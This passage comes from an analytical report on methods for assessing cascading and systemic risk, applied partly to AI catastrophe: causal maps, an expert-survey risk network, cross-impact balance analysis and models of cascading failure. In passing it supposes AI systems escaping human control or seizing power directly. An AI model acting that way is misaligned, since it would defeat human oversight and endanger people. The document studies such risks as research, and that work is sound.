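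Two of the four documented links concern how the boom grew, one concerns a fall in share prices, and one concerns an attack on data centres. The links that would turn a fall in share prices into a wider crisis are nearly all conjectures. Collins cites an estimate that a crash could destroy over $30 trillion in value, but also gives the opposing case that AI companies have real customers and fast-growing revenue, which may justify their share prices. He adds that a sharp correction could come even if AI eventually transforms the economy, as happened with railways and the early internet.

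The worst outcome on this map is a severe recession, which is far short of the death of 10% of humanity. Connecting it to a global catastrophe would require adding links through war, famine or the loss of control over AI. It is unclear whether some of those links would raise or lower the risk. A crash might lead AI companies to cut their safety teams, but it would also leave them less money to train more powerful systems.

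### Recurring patterns and a wider assessment

Analysts can base some maps on system archetypes, which are simple arrangements of loops that occur in many different systems. *Polycrisis patterns* (Collste, Apetrei and colleagues, 2025) adapts three of these archetypes to interacting crises.

In one pattern, which they call Converging Constraints, growth reinforces itself until it meets a limit, and limits in several systems make one another worse. In their example, emissions from combustion engines heat the planet, so people use more air conditioning and power stations burn more fuel. Data centres could follow the same pattern if power shortages, water shortages and local opposition all restricted them at once. Collins cites a forecast that data centres' worldwide electricity demand will rise from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030.

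In Deepening Divides, those already ahead receive more resources and move further ahead. Rich countries can protect themselves against climate damage, which weakens their reasons to prevent it. Poor countries suffer most and lose the means to catch up. Crises then make cooperation harder, which preserves the gap. Investment in AI could have a similar effect if countries that already have data centres attracted most of the new money.

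Crisis Deferral describes a quick fix that makes the original problem worse later or creates a crisis elsewhere. Doctors who overuse antibiotics cure infections now but help resistant bacteria spread. Some technology companies are building their own gas power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. This solves an immediate shortage but adds to carbon emissions, and Collins points out that extreme weather can interrupt the gas supply too.

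Each archetype also suggests where to intervene. In Crisis Deferral, for example, the remedy is to address the underlying cause, even if an emergency also requires a quick fix. But the fact that a story fits an archetype is weak evidence that the story is true. Collste and colleagues describe their diagrams as illustrations and leave empirical testing for later work. They also say they are unsure of the signs in several loops of the combustion engine example. By the multiplication rule, any of those loops could be balancing where they drew it as reinforcing, or the reverse.

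In *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025) propose a broader procedure, developed by examining two recent global crises in food and energy. They ask analysts to study how a system is organised, including its objectives and its political economy (who holds power in it and who profits from it), and to look for responses that would transform a dangerous system instead of only repairing it. Throughout, analysts should work across disciplines, consider non-human life, and explain the uncertainty in their data and methods.

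Applying this procedure to the data-centre boom would raise questions that the table above leaves out, such as who earns fees from arranging the loans and who bears the loss if the borrowers default. Researchers could check their analysis of the food and energy crises against events because those crises had already happened, but they cannot do the same for an AI catastrophe.

### Where the maps break down

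Whether a situation counts as a polycrisis can depend on how the analyst divides it into systems, because the definition requires crises in more than one system. In 2024 the Cascade Institute used eight systems and treated the environment as one of them. In 2025 it used nine and separated climate from ecology, so extreme heat that destroys a forest changed from a problem within one system to an interaction between two. The 2008 crisis falls within a single system if the map covers only the economy, but it becomes a polycrisis if the map also includes the food shortages and political unrest of the time.

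The arrows also don't show how much each cause contributes. Suppose three arrows point to famine, and each cause has an independent 50% chance of occurring. If any one cause is enough, the chance of famine is 87.5%. If all three are necessary, it is 12.5%. Both cases produce the same map. Preventing one cause would lower the risk to 75% in the first case and to zero in the second, so a government needs to know which case it faces before it spends money. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that settling it may take more research.

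The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* is more systematic. It uses cross-impact balance analysis, in which researchers judge how strongly each possible future of one system would favour or hinder the possible futures of the others. An energy shortage in 2040, for example, might favour conflict between countries and hinder economic growth. The method then searches for combinations of futures that support one another. Researchers must therefore consider every pair of systems, including pairs they would have left unconnected in a drawing. But the results still depend on their judgement, and a combination of futures that support one another is not necessarily likely.

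An analyst can also fit a map to any outcome. If a shock leads to a crisis, they can say that stresses had weakened the system, and if it does little harm, that the system was still resilient. Testing these explanations would require measuring resilience before the shock. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they still need workable indicators of whether a global system is within its normal range.

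Lawrence's group replies that maps are a source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by process tracing. This method of historical research looks for evidence of each step between a cause and its effect in a particular case. To test the link between the drone strikes in the United Arab Emirates and the banking disruption, for instance, a researcher could find out which banks used the damaged data centres, when their payments failed, and whether banks that used other sites kept working. If payments failed at the same moment at banks with no connection to the damaged sites, something else was probably responsible, and the researcher should remove the arrow from the map.

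Tracing the steps from one event to the next works well for links that have already operated, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers can test only the early links, such as the spread of one faulty model through many companies. Even a successful test shows only that a link operated once, under particular conditions. To estimate how likely it is to operate again and how much damage it would do, researchers need numbers from other sources.

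## Risk networks built from expert judgement

One way to quantify a causal map is to ask many experts which risks lead to which others and count their answers. The result is a network in which the risks are nodes joined by links. The best-known example is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which uses a survey of business leaders, officials, academics and others from August and September 2025.

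### How answers become a map

The Forum used responses from 1,302 people, 934 of whom answered the question about links. Each respondent saw 10 risks drawn at random from a list of 33. For each one, they could name up to five risks from the full list that it was likely to trigger. Someone who saw "cyber insecurity", for example, might have picked "disruptions to critical infrastructure" and "crime and illicit economic activity".

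The Forum then counted how often respondents named each link and left out those named by fewer than 25%. If everyone answered for all 10 of their risks, about 283 people considered any given risk, so a link needed about 71 votes to appear. Even if they were a random sample of experts, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a link with true support of 23% could appear on the map by chance while one with 27% was left out. People who picked five of the other 32 risks at random would name each one about 16% of the time, which is not far below the threshold.

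### Where AI appears

The Forum's item for AI is called "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7. AI averaged 3.50 over the next two years, which put it 30th out of 33, and 5.28 over the next ten, which put it 5th, the largest rise of any risk. When the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came 8th, chosen by only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people. AI can rank 8th on this question and 30th for two-year severity because a small group of very worried people can lift a risk up a list of first choices without much effect on its average severity.

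On the Forum's map, 13 other risks surround AI:

- **Technology and information:** misinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and the adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies
- **Economy and infrastructure:** unemployment, disruptions to supply chains, disruptions to critical infrastructure, and economic confrontation between countries
- **Society:** inequality, polarization, crime, and the erosion of human rights

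The World Economic Forum names misinformation and cyber insecurity as the risks most closely associated with AI. Other risks can also lead to AI harms, which survey respondents named as the third most common consequence of trouble with frontier technologies such as quantum computing.

The 13 do not include armed conflict or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Yet the chapter on AI in the same report warns that small groups could use AI to design bioweapons, and that automated military systems could escalate a crisis within seconds. The wording of the survey question may explain the difference, because it asked respondents to name up to five *likely* consequences. Someone who thought of job losses, deepfakes and hacking had little room for an unlikely consequence that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Loss of control over AI is missing because it isn't a separate item on the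 list, so it shares a node with every other harm from AI, including faulty chatbots.

### Links that only make things worse

Respondents could say that one risk triggers another, but not that it makes another less likely. For example, the list of risks includes both unemployment and labour shortages. If AI replaces many workers, it should worsen unemployment and ease labour shortages, but the map can show only the effect on unemployment.

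A dampening loop needs at least one link with a minus sign, where an increase in one risk reduces another. The World Economic Forum's map has no such links, so every loop on it is self-reinforcing. The Forum warns that AI's effects on jobs, trust and surveillance could form self-reinforcing loops. Such loops are possible, but the survey is not evidence for them, because respondents had no way to report any other kind.

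The question also covers only one cause at a time, so respondents cannot report that causes have an effect only in combination. For example, a respondent may believe that a cyberattack on a power grid would cause a famine only if a drought had already ruined the harvest. For this respondent, neither yes nor no is the right answer to whether cyberattacks trigger famine.

### What "most connected" measures

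A node's centrality is its importance within a network. The simplest measure counts a node's links, and a more refined one gives extra weight to links that more people named. The Forum's measure, "risk influence", counts the links that respondents drew in both directions. By that measure, inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running, followed closely by economic downturn.

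Adding a risk's incoming and outgoing links into one score can mislead. Suppose a pandemic triggers six other risks and nothing on the map triggers it, poor health results from six other risks and triggers none, and inequality has three causes and three effects. Each scores six, so a government that set its priorities by total score would treat them as equal. But preventing the pandemic would remove one cause of six other problems, improving health would prevent none of the other risks, and reducing inequality would interrupt some of the routes by which one crisis leads to another.

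A risk's centrality also depends on how the list separates risks into items, just as the Cascade Institute's count of stresses depends on whether climate and ecology are separate systems. Suppose 40% of respondents link AI to cyber insecurity. If the Forum replaced that item with "cybercrime" and "cyber espionage", and the votes split evenly between them, each link would get 20% and neither would appear on the map. For this edition the Forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", a broader phrase that probably attracts more votes.

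AI is particularly hard to separate from other risks. The World Economic Forum defines the AI risk as the "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI", so a deepfake that spreads during an election counts as both AI and misinformation, and the two are linked partly by definition. The Forum suggests that AI ranks 30th over two years either because respondents think its dangers are distant or because they see it as part of other risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, the ranking understates how much of the near-term danger involves AI.

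Centrality can also understate catastrophic risks, because it measures how many other risks a risk is tied to. An AI system seizing power directly, without first causing unemployment, polarization or a financial crash, would have almost no links. It would therefore look unimportant on the map, even though most single-pathway models are about this outcome.

### Agreement is not causation

The Forum's respondents read many of the same newspapers and attend some of the same meetings, so 71 votes for a link from AI to polarization may reflect a few widely shared articles. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had each traced the link independently and found the same mechanism. Respondents may also report that one risk triggers another when both have a common cause. Someone who notices that misinformation and polarization have risen together could report that one causes the other, when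 a change in how people get their news may be driving both.

The answers also change with the news. Economic confrontation between countries rose eight places in a year to rank as the most severe risk for the next two years. It ranked only 19th for the next ten years, although 57% of respondents expected the world to be turbulent or stormy at the end of that period.

Members of the Cascade Institute had seen a similar pattern in the 2024 report. In their exchange *Are we doing any better?* (Lawrence and Homer-Dixon, 2024), Lawrence credits the Forum with adding direction to its maps that year. Earlier maps had mostly treated links as correlations, without the direction needed to look for feedback. But he also points out that the report called a spiral of job cuts and falling spending a "negative" feedback loop, when it is self-reinforcing and therefore positive.

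Homer-Dixon is harsher. He objects that a question behind one of the figures seems to assume that each risk has a single cause. He also notes that the list has no item for food crises. The 2026 list still has no separate item for food. He adds that war between countries ranked fifth in the short term but was missing from the ten-year list, although nearly two-thirds of respondents expected upheaval or catastrophe by then. According to Lawrence, Homer-Dixon concluded that the report offered neither anything fundamentally new nor an accurate picture of global risk.

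That verdict seems slightly too harsh. The survey is a reasonable record of what well-connected people believe, and governments and companies often act on such beliefs. Researchers can also use it as a source of links to test by process tracing.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis, which the Cascade Institute uses in its Polycrisis Core Model, avoids some of these problems by asking experts for more detail. The earliest work cited in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) is a 1968 paper by Gordon and Hayward on forecasting with a matrix of influences. Weimer-Jehle published the balance version in 2006. According to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the research centre that developed the method, it suits problems that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work out in their heads.

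The analyst first chooses a set of factors and gives each one a few possible states. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). The scores can also come from published research or an experienced analyst's own estimates, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

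A scenario picks one state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the influences on every state:

score of state *l* of factor *j* = sum of C(*i* → *l*) over all other factors *i*

Here C(*i* → *l*) is the influence that factor *i*, in its state in this scenario, exerts on state *l*. The scenario is self-consistent if each factor's chosen state scores at least as high as that factor's other states, which means the combined influence of the other factors doesn't favour a different state for any factor.

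### A matrix with three AI factors

The scores below are invented for illustration. The factors are the race between AI developers (fierce or calm), the rules governments impose on them (weak or strict), and serious AI accidents (frequent or rare). Each row shows how one of these states influences the states in the columns.

| | Race fierce | Race calm | Rules weak | Rules strict | Accidents frequent | Accidents rare |
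|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race fierce** | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Race calm** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Rules weak** | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Rules strict** | −2 | +2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Accidents frequent** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Accidents rare** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

A fierce race makes weak rules more likely because governments fear falling behind, and it makes accidents more likely because developers hurry. Frequent accidents make strict rules and a calmer race only slightly more likely.

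Take the scenario with a fierce race, weak rules and frequent accidents. Weak rules favour the fierce race by 2 and accidents hinder it by 1, so it scores +1, against −1 for a calm race. Weak rules also score +1 (2 from the race, minus 1 from accidents), and frequent accidents score +3. Each chosen state beats its alternative, so the scenario is self-consistent. With two states per factor and opposite scores, a chosen state wins whenever its own score is positive. There are eight scenarios to check:

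| Race | Rules | Accidents | Scores of the chosen states | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | Weak | Frequent | +1, +1, +3 | Yes |
| Fierce | Weak | Rare | +3, +3, −3 | No |
| Fierce | Strict | Frequent | −3, −1, +1 | No |
| Fierce | Strict | Rare | −1, −3, −1 | No |
| Calm | Weak | Frequent | −1, −3, −1 | No |
| Calm | Weak | Rare | −3, −1, +1 | No |
| Calm | Strict | Frequent | +3, +3, −3 | No |
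| Calm | Strict | Rare | +1, +1, +3 | Yes |

Two futures are self-consistent, one dangerous and one fairly safe. If governments responded much more strongly to accidents, so that frequent accidents favoured strict rules by 3 and hindered weak rules by 3, weak rules would score 2 − 3 = −1 in the dangerous future. That future would no longer be self-consistent, and only the safer one would remain. If both effects were 2 instead of 3, weak and strict rules would tie, and the method would still accept the dangerous future as consistent.

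So the conclusion depends on how strongly governments react to accidents, which is close to Carlsmith and Soares's disagreement about whether societies learn from warnings. A survey like the Forum's would leave out this reaction, because respondents could only name risks that accidents trigger, and strict rules are not a risk. The resulting map would show a fierce race and weak rules worsening each other and both causing accidents, with nothing to counteract them.

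### How far to trust the scores

The experts scoring a real matrix would be unsure of many scores. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, therefore attach a confidence level from 1 to 5 to every score. They then run the analysis many times, varying each score at random, with a standard deviation that ranges from 1.5 points at the lowest confidence level to 0.2 at the highest.

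In the example above, suppose the experts give accidents a score of +1 for favouring strict rules, but with the lowest confidence. If only this score and its opposite vary, following a normal distribution, the dangerous future drops out in about 25% of runs. With the highest confidence, it would almost never drop out. These percentages describe how firmly the judgements support a scenario, not how likely it is.

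Ross and Ross also list weaknesses of the panels that supply the scores. Organisers usually pick a small group instead of a representative sample, a dominant member can steer the consensus, and the records rarely preserve dissent. Ross and Ross instead have a language model play five experts who debate each score before agreeing on it. This is cheap, and readers can trace every decision in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But one model plays all five experts, so they probably share its blind spots. Ross and Ross tested the approach on Germany's energy transition, and if researchers used it for AI futures, a model would also be judging the dangers of systems like itself.

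### Published uses on AI futures

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis, the wider family of methods, to generate scenarios for AI. They arrived at four clusters:

- slow progress, with AI spreading in a world of protectionism and isolated countries
- moderate progress, with power passing from governments to the leading AI companies
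- moderate progress, with many less capable systems spreading through different parts of the economy
- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country

Each cluster came with different risks, which helps a threat modeller because a chain that begins with one dominant AI system fits the fourth cluster much better than the third. But slow progress already looks unlikely, and no cluster covers fast progress led by American companies, which is closer to what has happened since. A set of self-consistent scenarios can therefore miss the actual future if the experts' scores or the analyst's choice of factors rule it out.

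The review encourages AI companies to use the method before important decisions. A company could ask how releasing a new model would change the chances that competitors release theirs or that investors fund new rivals. The review recommends asking experts for probabilities instead of scores on a scale, which would make the results easier to compare with a single-pathway model. Its search found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy, and it reports that the simulations in most of the software concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

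### What each method can show

| | Forum survey | Cross-impact balance analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question for experts | Which risks is this one likely to trigger? | How strongly does each state favour or hinder each other state? |
| Influences that reduce a risk | Missing | Included |
| Several causes acting together | Missing | Added up, so two weak influences can outweigh a strong one |
| Result | Ranked risks and links | Combinations of states that sustain one another |
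| Probability of a catastrophe | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Main weakness | Depends on how the list divides the risks | One doubtful score can add or remove a future |

The survey covers more risks because each answer takes little effort. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores and allowed more than 14 million scenarios. Scoring all 33 of the Forum's risks, with only two states each, would take 4,224 scores and produce about 8.6 billion scenarios. A researcher could use the survey to choose a few factors widely considered important, then ask a smaller panel to score how each one amplifies or dampens the others. This would help fill in the dampening influences missing from the survey, but the panel might still leave out an unlikely catastrophe, as the survey's respondents did.

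Cross-impact balance analysis is also limited, particularly for studying polycrises, because it looks for futures that can last, whereas Lawrence's group defines a crisis as a period when a system has left its stable range. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their version does not model such breaks, even with random shocks added.

In the example with stronger government reactions, the analyst can start from the dangerous future and repeatedly update all three factors to their highest-scoring states. Governments first tighten the rules, then the race calms down, and finally accidents become rare. Accidents stay frequent until that last step, and any one of them could be the catastrophe, but the list of self-consistent scenarios contains only the final calm future.

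## Mathematical models of cascading failure

Cascade models measure how much of a system fails before it settles, whereas cross-impact balance analysis can only find the states in which it might settle. In a cascade model, the analyst chooses a rule for how one failure causes another and then works out how far failures spread. The best-known rules come from research on blackouts, social fads, linked infrastructure and banks.

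### Branching processes

In a branching process, each failure independently causes a random number of further failures, λ (lambda) on average. Those failures cause others in turn, and the cascade stops when a whole stage causes none. One initial failure leads on average to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + ... = 1 / (1 − λ)

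| λ | Expected failures, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

An analyst who estimates λ at 0.90 when its true value is 0.95 will expect half the true number of failures. The same error matters much less when failures spread less, since raising λ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the total only from 2 to about 2.2. The formula is therefore least reliable for fragile systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

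Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. With λ at 0.90, 41% of initial failures cause no others, and a few very large cascades account for most of the average of 10. Once λ reaches 1, the average total is infinite, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to break. Even at a λ of 1.2, though, a cascade that starts with one failure dies out 69% of the time, so three incidents in a row would all die out about a third of the time. Three incidents that die out are therefore weak evidence that λ is below 1.

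Power grids offer the best test, because utilities record when each transmission line fails. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) analysed 8,864 outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new stage within a cascade if it came more than a minute after. Each outage led to 0.29 others on average. With this value, the formula gives 1.4 outages in total for every initial one, which matches the recorded average.

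But a constant λ of 0.29 badly underestimates long cascades. At that rate, the 6,254 initial outages would have led to about 13 outages in the fifth stage after them and practically none in the tenth, but the utility recorded 95 and 31. Dobson and Carreras found that λ rose as a cascade went on, from 0.18 in the first stage to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, before levelling off at about 0.75. Each lost line can weaken the rest of the grid, so later failures spread more easily than early ones. When they let λ rise, their model closely matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes. However, they had estimated λ from the same records, so the match shows that the model fits this utility's data but not that it can forecast cascades.

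λ also depends on conditions outside the grid. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used 14 years of one utility's records and counted the stages in each cascade, including the initial one. The counts fit a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* stages is proportional to 1/*k*^*s*. A smaller *s* means more long cascades. The value was 3.1 without storms and 2.2 during them, which implies that 3.7% of cascades in a storm run to ten or more stages, against 0.4% at other times. An analyst who measured λ only in good weather would miss most of the danger.

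Such a formula also gives probabilities for cascades much larger than any on record. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024), which fits the same kind of distribution to data from two American grids, notes that the fit extrapolates to patterns of any size and that a researcher could impose an upper limit instead. This choice barely affects estimates for ordinary outages, but it could greatly change those for the rare disasters that interest catastrophe researchers.

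Estimates of λ based on timing also mix domino effects with common causes. To find out how much of the clustering was coincidence, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, 2015) kept the real outages but gave them random times. The average λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the clustering reflects real dependence between outages. But timing alone cannot show whether one line's failure overloaded another or the same storm knocked down both.

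The formula for the expected total also assumes that an unlimited number of components can fail. Real grids have a finite number of lines, and *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) adapts the estimate of λ to cascades that reach such a limit.

### Watts's threshold model

A branching process ignores who is connected to whom. The sociologist Duncan Watts included these connections in a model he designed mainly for people who copy one another, such as when deciding whether to see a film or buy a new gadget. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts 2002), each node has a threshold φ (phi) and switches state, or "fails", once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed. It never switches back.

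Suppose every threshold is 0.18. A node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours survives the first failure, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to topple it. A small shock can grow into a global cascade, one that reaches a substantial share of even an enormous network, only if the vulnerable nodes form a large connected cluster. This happens when

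sum over all *k* of *k*(*k* − 1) × ρ(*k*) × *p*(*k*) > *z*

Here *p*(*k*) is the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, ρ(*k*) is the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. The factor *k* appears because a failure is more likely to reach a node with many neighbours, and the factor *k* − 1 appears because the failure can then spread to any neighbour except the one it came from. Dividing both sides by *z* turns the left side into a λ for the early part of the cascade, and the condition becomes λ > 1.

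In a random network where every threshold is 0.18, this early λ works out as follows:

| Average number of neighbours | Early λ | Global cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.3 | No |

Global cascades are possible only at intermediate numbers of links, a range Watts calls the cascade window. When nodes have very few links, a failure cannot spread far, and when they have very many, one failed neighbour is too small a fraction of the total to make a node fail. Here the window runs from an average of about one neighbour to about six. As a rough guide for fairly uniform networks, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the condition for global cascades as a threshold below 1 divided by the average number of neighbours.

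Near the lower edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes, so small ones give some warning of larger ones. Near the upper edge, almost every shock dies out immediately, but the rare cascade that takes hold spreads through nearly the whole network. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to a network of 1,000 nodes near this edge, and only one caused a global cascade. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others in advance. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who tested 300 shocks would have a 74% chance of seeing no global cascade, and might well conclude that the network was safe.

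Differences in the nodes' thresholds make a network more fragile, because a few easily toppled nodes can start a cascade that uniform nodes would have stopped. When the number of neighbours varies widely, the network copes better with random shocks, because poorly connected nodes are easy to topple but pass little on. Highly connected nodes are then the most dangerous places for a cascade to start.

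Watts acknowledged that he lacked the data on cascade sizes needed to test his predictions. The rule that failures pass between neighbours does not fit blackouts well, because when a line fails, its power reroutes through the rest of the grid and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues found that, among cascades that spread, the next stage involved the same line tripping again in 23% of cases, a neighbouring line in 17%, and a line farther away in 60%.

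### Two networks that depend on each other

The models so far describe a single network, but a polycrisis involves several systems. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a widely cited model of two systems. In its example, power stations rely on the computers in a communication network for control, and those computers rely on the stations for electricity.

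Each node in one network depends on one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. The cascade then goes back and forth:

1. Some power stations fail, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. The loss of these stations cuts others off from the main power cluster, so they fail too, along with their computers.
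3. The loss of these computers cuts others off from the main communication cluster, and their power stations fail.
4. The process repeats until a round causes no further failures.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node within each network, and *S* the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

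The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the main cluster. With two networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the probability is squared:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

Squaring makes the collapse both earlier and more abrupt. A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. At that point each surviving node has on average one surviving neighbour, which is the same boundary as λ = 1. Two interdependent networks need *p* to be above 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the thresholds are 25% and 61.4%. Solving the two formulas for this case gives:

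| Nodes left after the initial damage | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the initial damage increases. The interdependent pair still has over a third of its nodes working when 62% survive the initial damage, but none when 61% survive. The drop would be less sharp in a real system of limited size, because chance decides which nodes fail.

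Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, stop helping when networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails if that node becomes isolated. The cascade also becomes very long when the initial damage is just past the critical amount. Reducing the excess damage to a quarter makes the collapse take about twice as many stages. In a real system, the extra stages could give people time to act, but the model doesn't include repairs.

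The result depends on the strong assumptions that every node needs a partner in the other network, has no backup, and stops working if it is cut off from the main cluster. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), reports that the collapse is abrupt when the coupling is strong but gradual when it is weak, with fewer nodes depending on the other network. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that two systems will collapse suddenly just because they depend on each other.

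### When interdependence protects

Links between systems can also be beneficial. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model, in which load falls on random nodes like grains of sand. Any node that exceeds its capacity topples and passes its load to its neighbours, which may topple in turn.

They simulated two such networks and varied the proportion of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising that proportion from 0.05% to 7.5% cut by 70% the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the excess load. Adding still more links made large cascades more common again, because load could also spill over from the neighbour. The extra links also raised the total load that the system could hold, which left more to fuel a cascade.

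The number of links that best protected each network individually still made cascades across the whole system larger. The companion paper *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) concludes that sparse links stabilise the networks individually but destabilise them jointly. A grid owner who cares only about their own customers would therefore build links that increase the risk of a shared disaster.

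Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, challenged the Buldyrev model more directly. They simulated the Polish power grid, including how electricity reroutes after a failure, together with a communication network that lets operators see overloads and reduce demand before more lines fail. In each of 1,000 runs per setting, they disabled a random 5% of the grid's nodes and recorded whether the grid could still meet more than half of demand.

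The effect of connecting more power stations to the communication network depended on what happened when one side failed:

| Version | What happens after a failure | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication equipment always has backup power | Grid becomes more robust |
| Intermediate | Communication equipment may fail if its local area loses power | Grid becomes more robust |
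| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version, but a power station also shuts down when its communication equipment fails | Grid becomes less robust |
| Buldyrev-type model | Any failure passes to the partner | System becomes less robust |

Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable version as extreme, because engineers design grids to avoid such failures. In the two more realistic versions, the benefit of controlling the grid outweighed the harm from giving failures another route to spread. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), coupling likewise makes a smart grid more robust unless the failure of a control unit also causes the power station it serves to fail.

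This comparison is between simulations, and a different grid might behave differently. But it shows that the Buldyrev model, like many polycrisis maps, omits the benefits of links. People usually connect two systems because the connection is useful. If a model includes only the damage that can travel along a link, cutting the link will always look like an improvement.

### Financial contagion

In models of financial contagion, the nodes are banks and the links are loans between them. A bank's capital is the amount it can lose before it becomes insolvent. *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion* (2017) gives the rule for each round of a stress test:

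new capital = old capital − θ × (loans to banks that have just failed)

Here θ (theta) is the share of each loan that the lender never recovers. A bank fails when its losses exhaust its capital, and its lenders take losses in the next round. The test stops when a round passes without new failures.

The best-known version, by Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia, is essentially Watts's model with banks in place of people, as *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains. If a bank spreads its lending evenly and recovers nothing from failed borrowers, its threshold is its capital divided by its total loans to other banks. For example, a bank with capital of 4 that has lent 20 has a threshold of 20%. If it has four borrowers, one failure costs it 5 and ruins it. If it has ten, each failure costs it 2, so two must fail to ruin it. But having ten borrowers also exposes it to trouble at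 more banks.

Gai and Kapadia found that the probability of contagion rises and then falls as banks form more links, much as in the cascade window. Their system is "robust-yet-fragile", a phrase quoted by *Systemic Risk* (2019), because contagion may be very unlikely but still cause most banks to fail when it occurs.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links make a financial system more stable when shocks are small, but once shocks exceed a certain size, the same links spread them and make the system more fragile.

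Suppose ten banks each have 4 units of capital, and one fails without repaying its debts. In a dense network, the failed bank owes equal amounts to the other nine. In a sparse network where banks lend only in pairs, it owes everything to one partner.

| Unpaid debt | Dense network | Sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Each of the nine loses 3, and all survive | The partner fails |
| 90 | Each of the nine loses 10, and all fail | The partner fails, and the other eight survive |

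A regulator who tested these banks only with small shocks would recommend more links between them, which would make a large shock far more destructive. It is rarely obvious in advance whether an AI catastrophe would resemble the small shock or the large one.

Researchers have checked these models against bank data less thoroughly than they have checked branching processes against blackout data. Gai and Kapadia assumed banks of equal size with similar numbers of links, unlike those in real banking systems. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) reviews simulations in which some banks have many more links than others. These systems withstand the failure of a random bank better than evenly linked systems do, but are more vulnerable to the failure of the most connected bank. The review also lists many studies that apply the model to real banking systems, and raises the question of whether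 lending networks matter as much as researchers first thought.

Loans between banks may be most dangerous in combination with another source of contagion. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013) uses data on Austrian banks from early 2006 and supposes that they all hold the same asset, whose price falls as failing banks sell it. Adding the direct loans between banks made contagion more likely and more extensive. When the shared asset reached about 30% of each bank's holdings, the average extent of contagion jumped. Studying a common cause and a domino effect separately can therefore underestimate the damage they do together.

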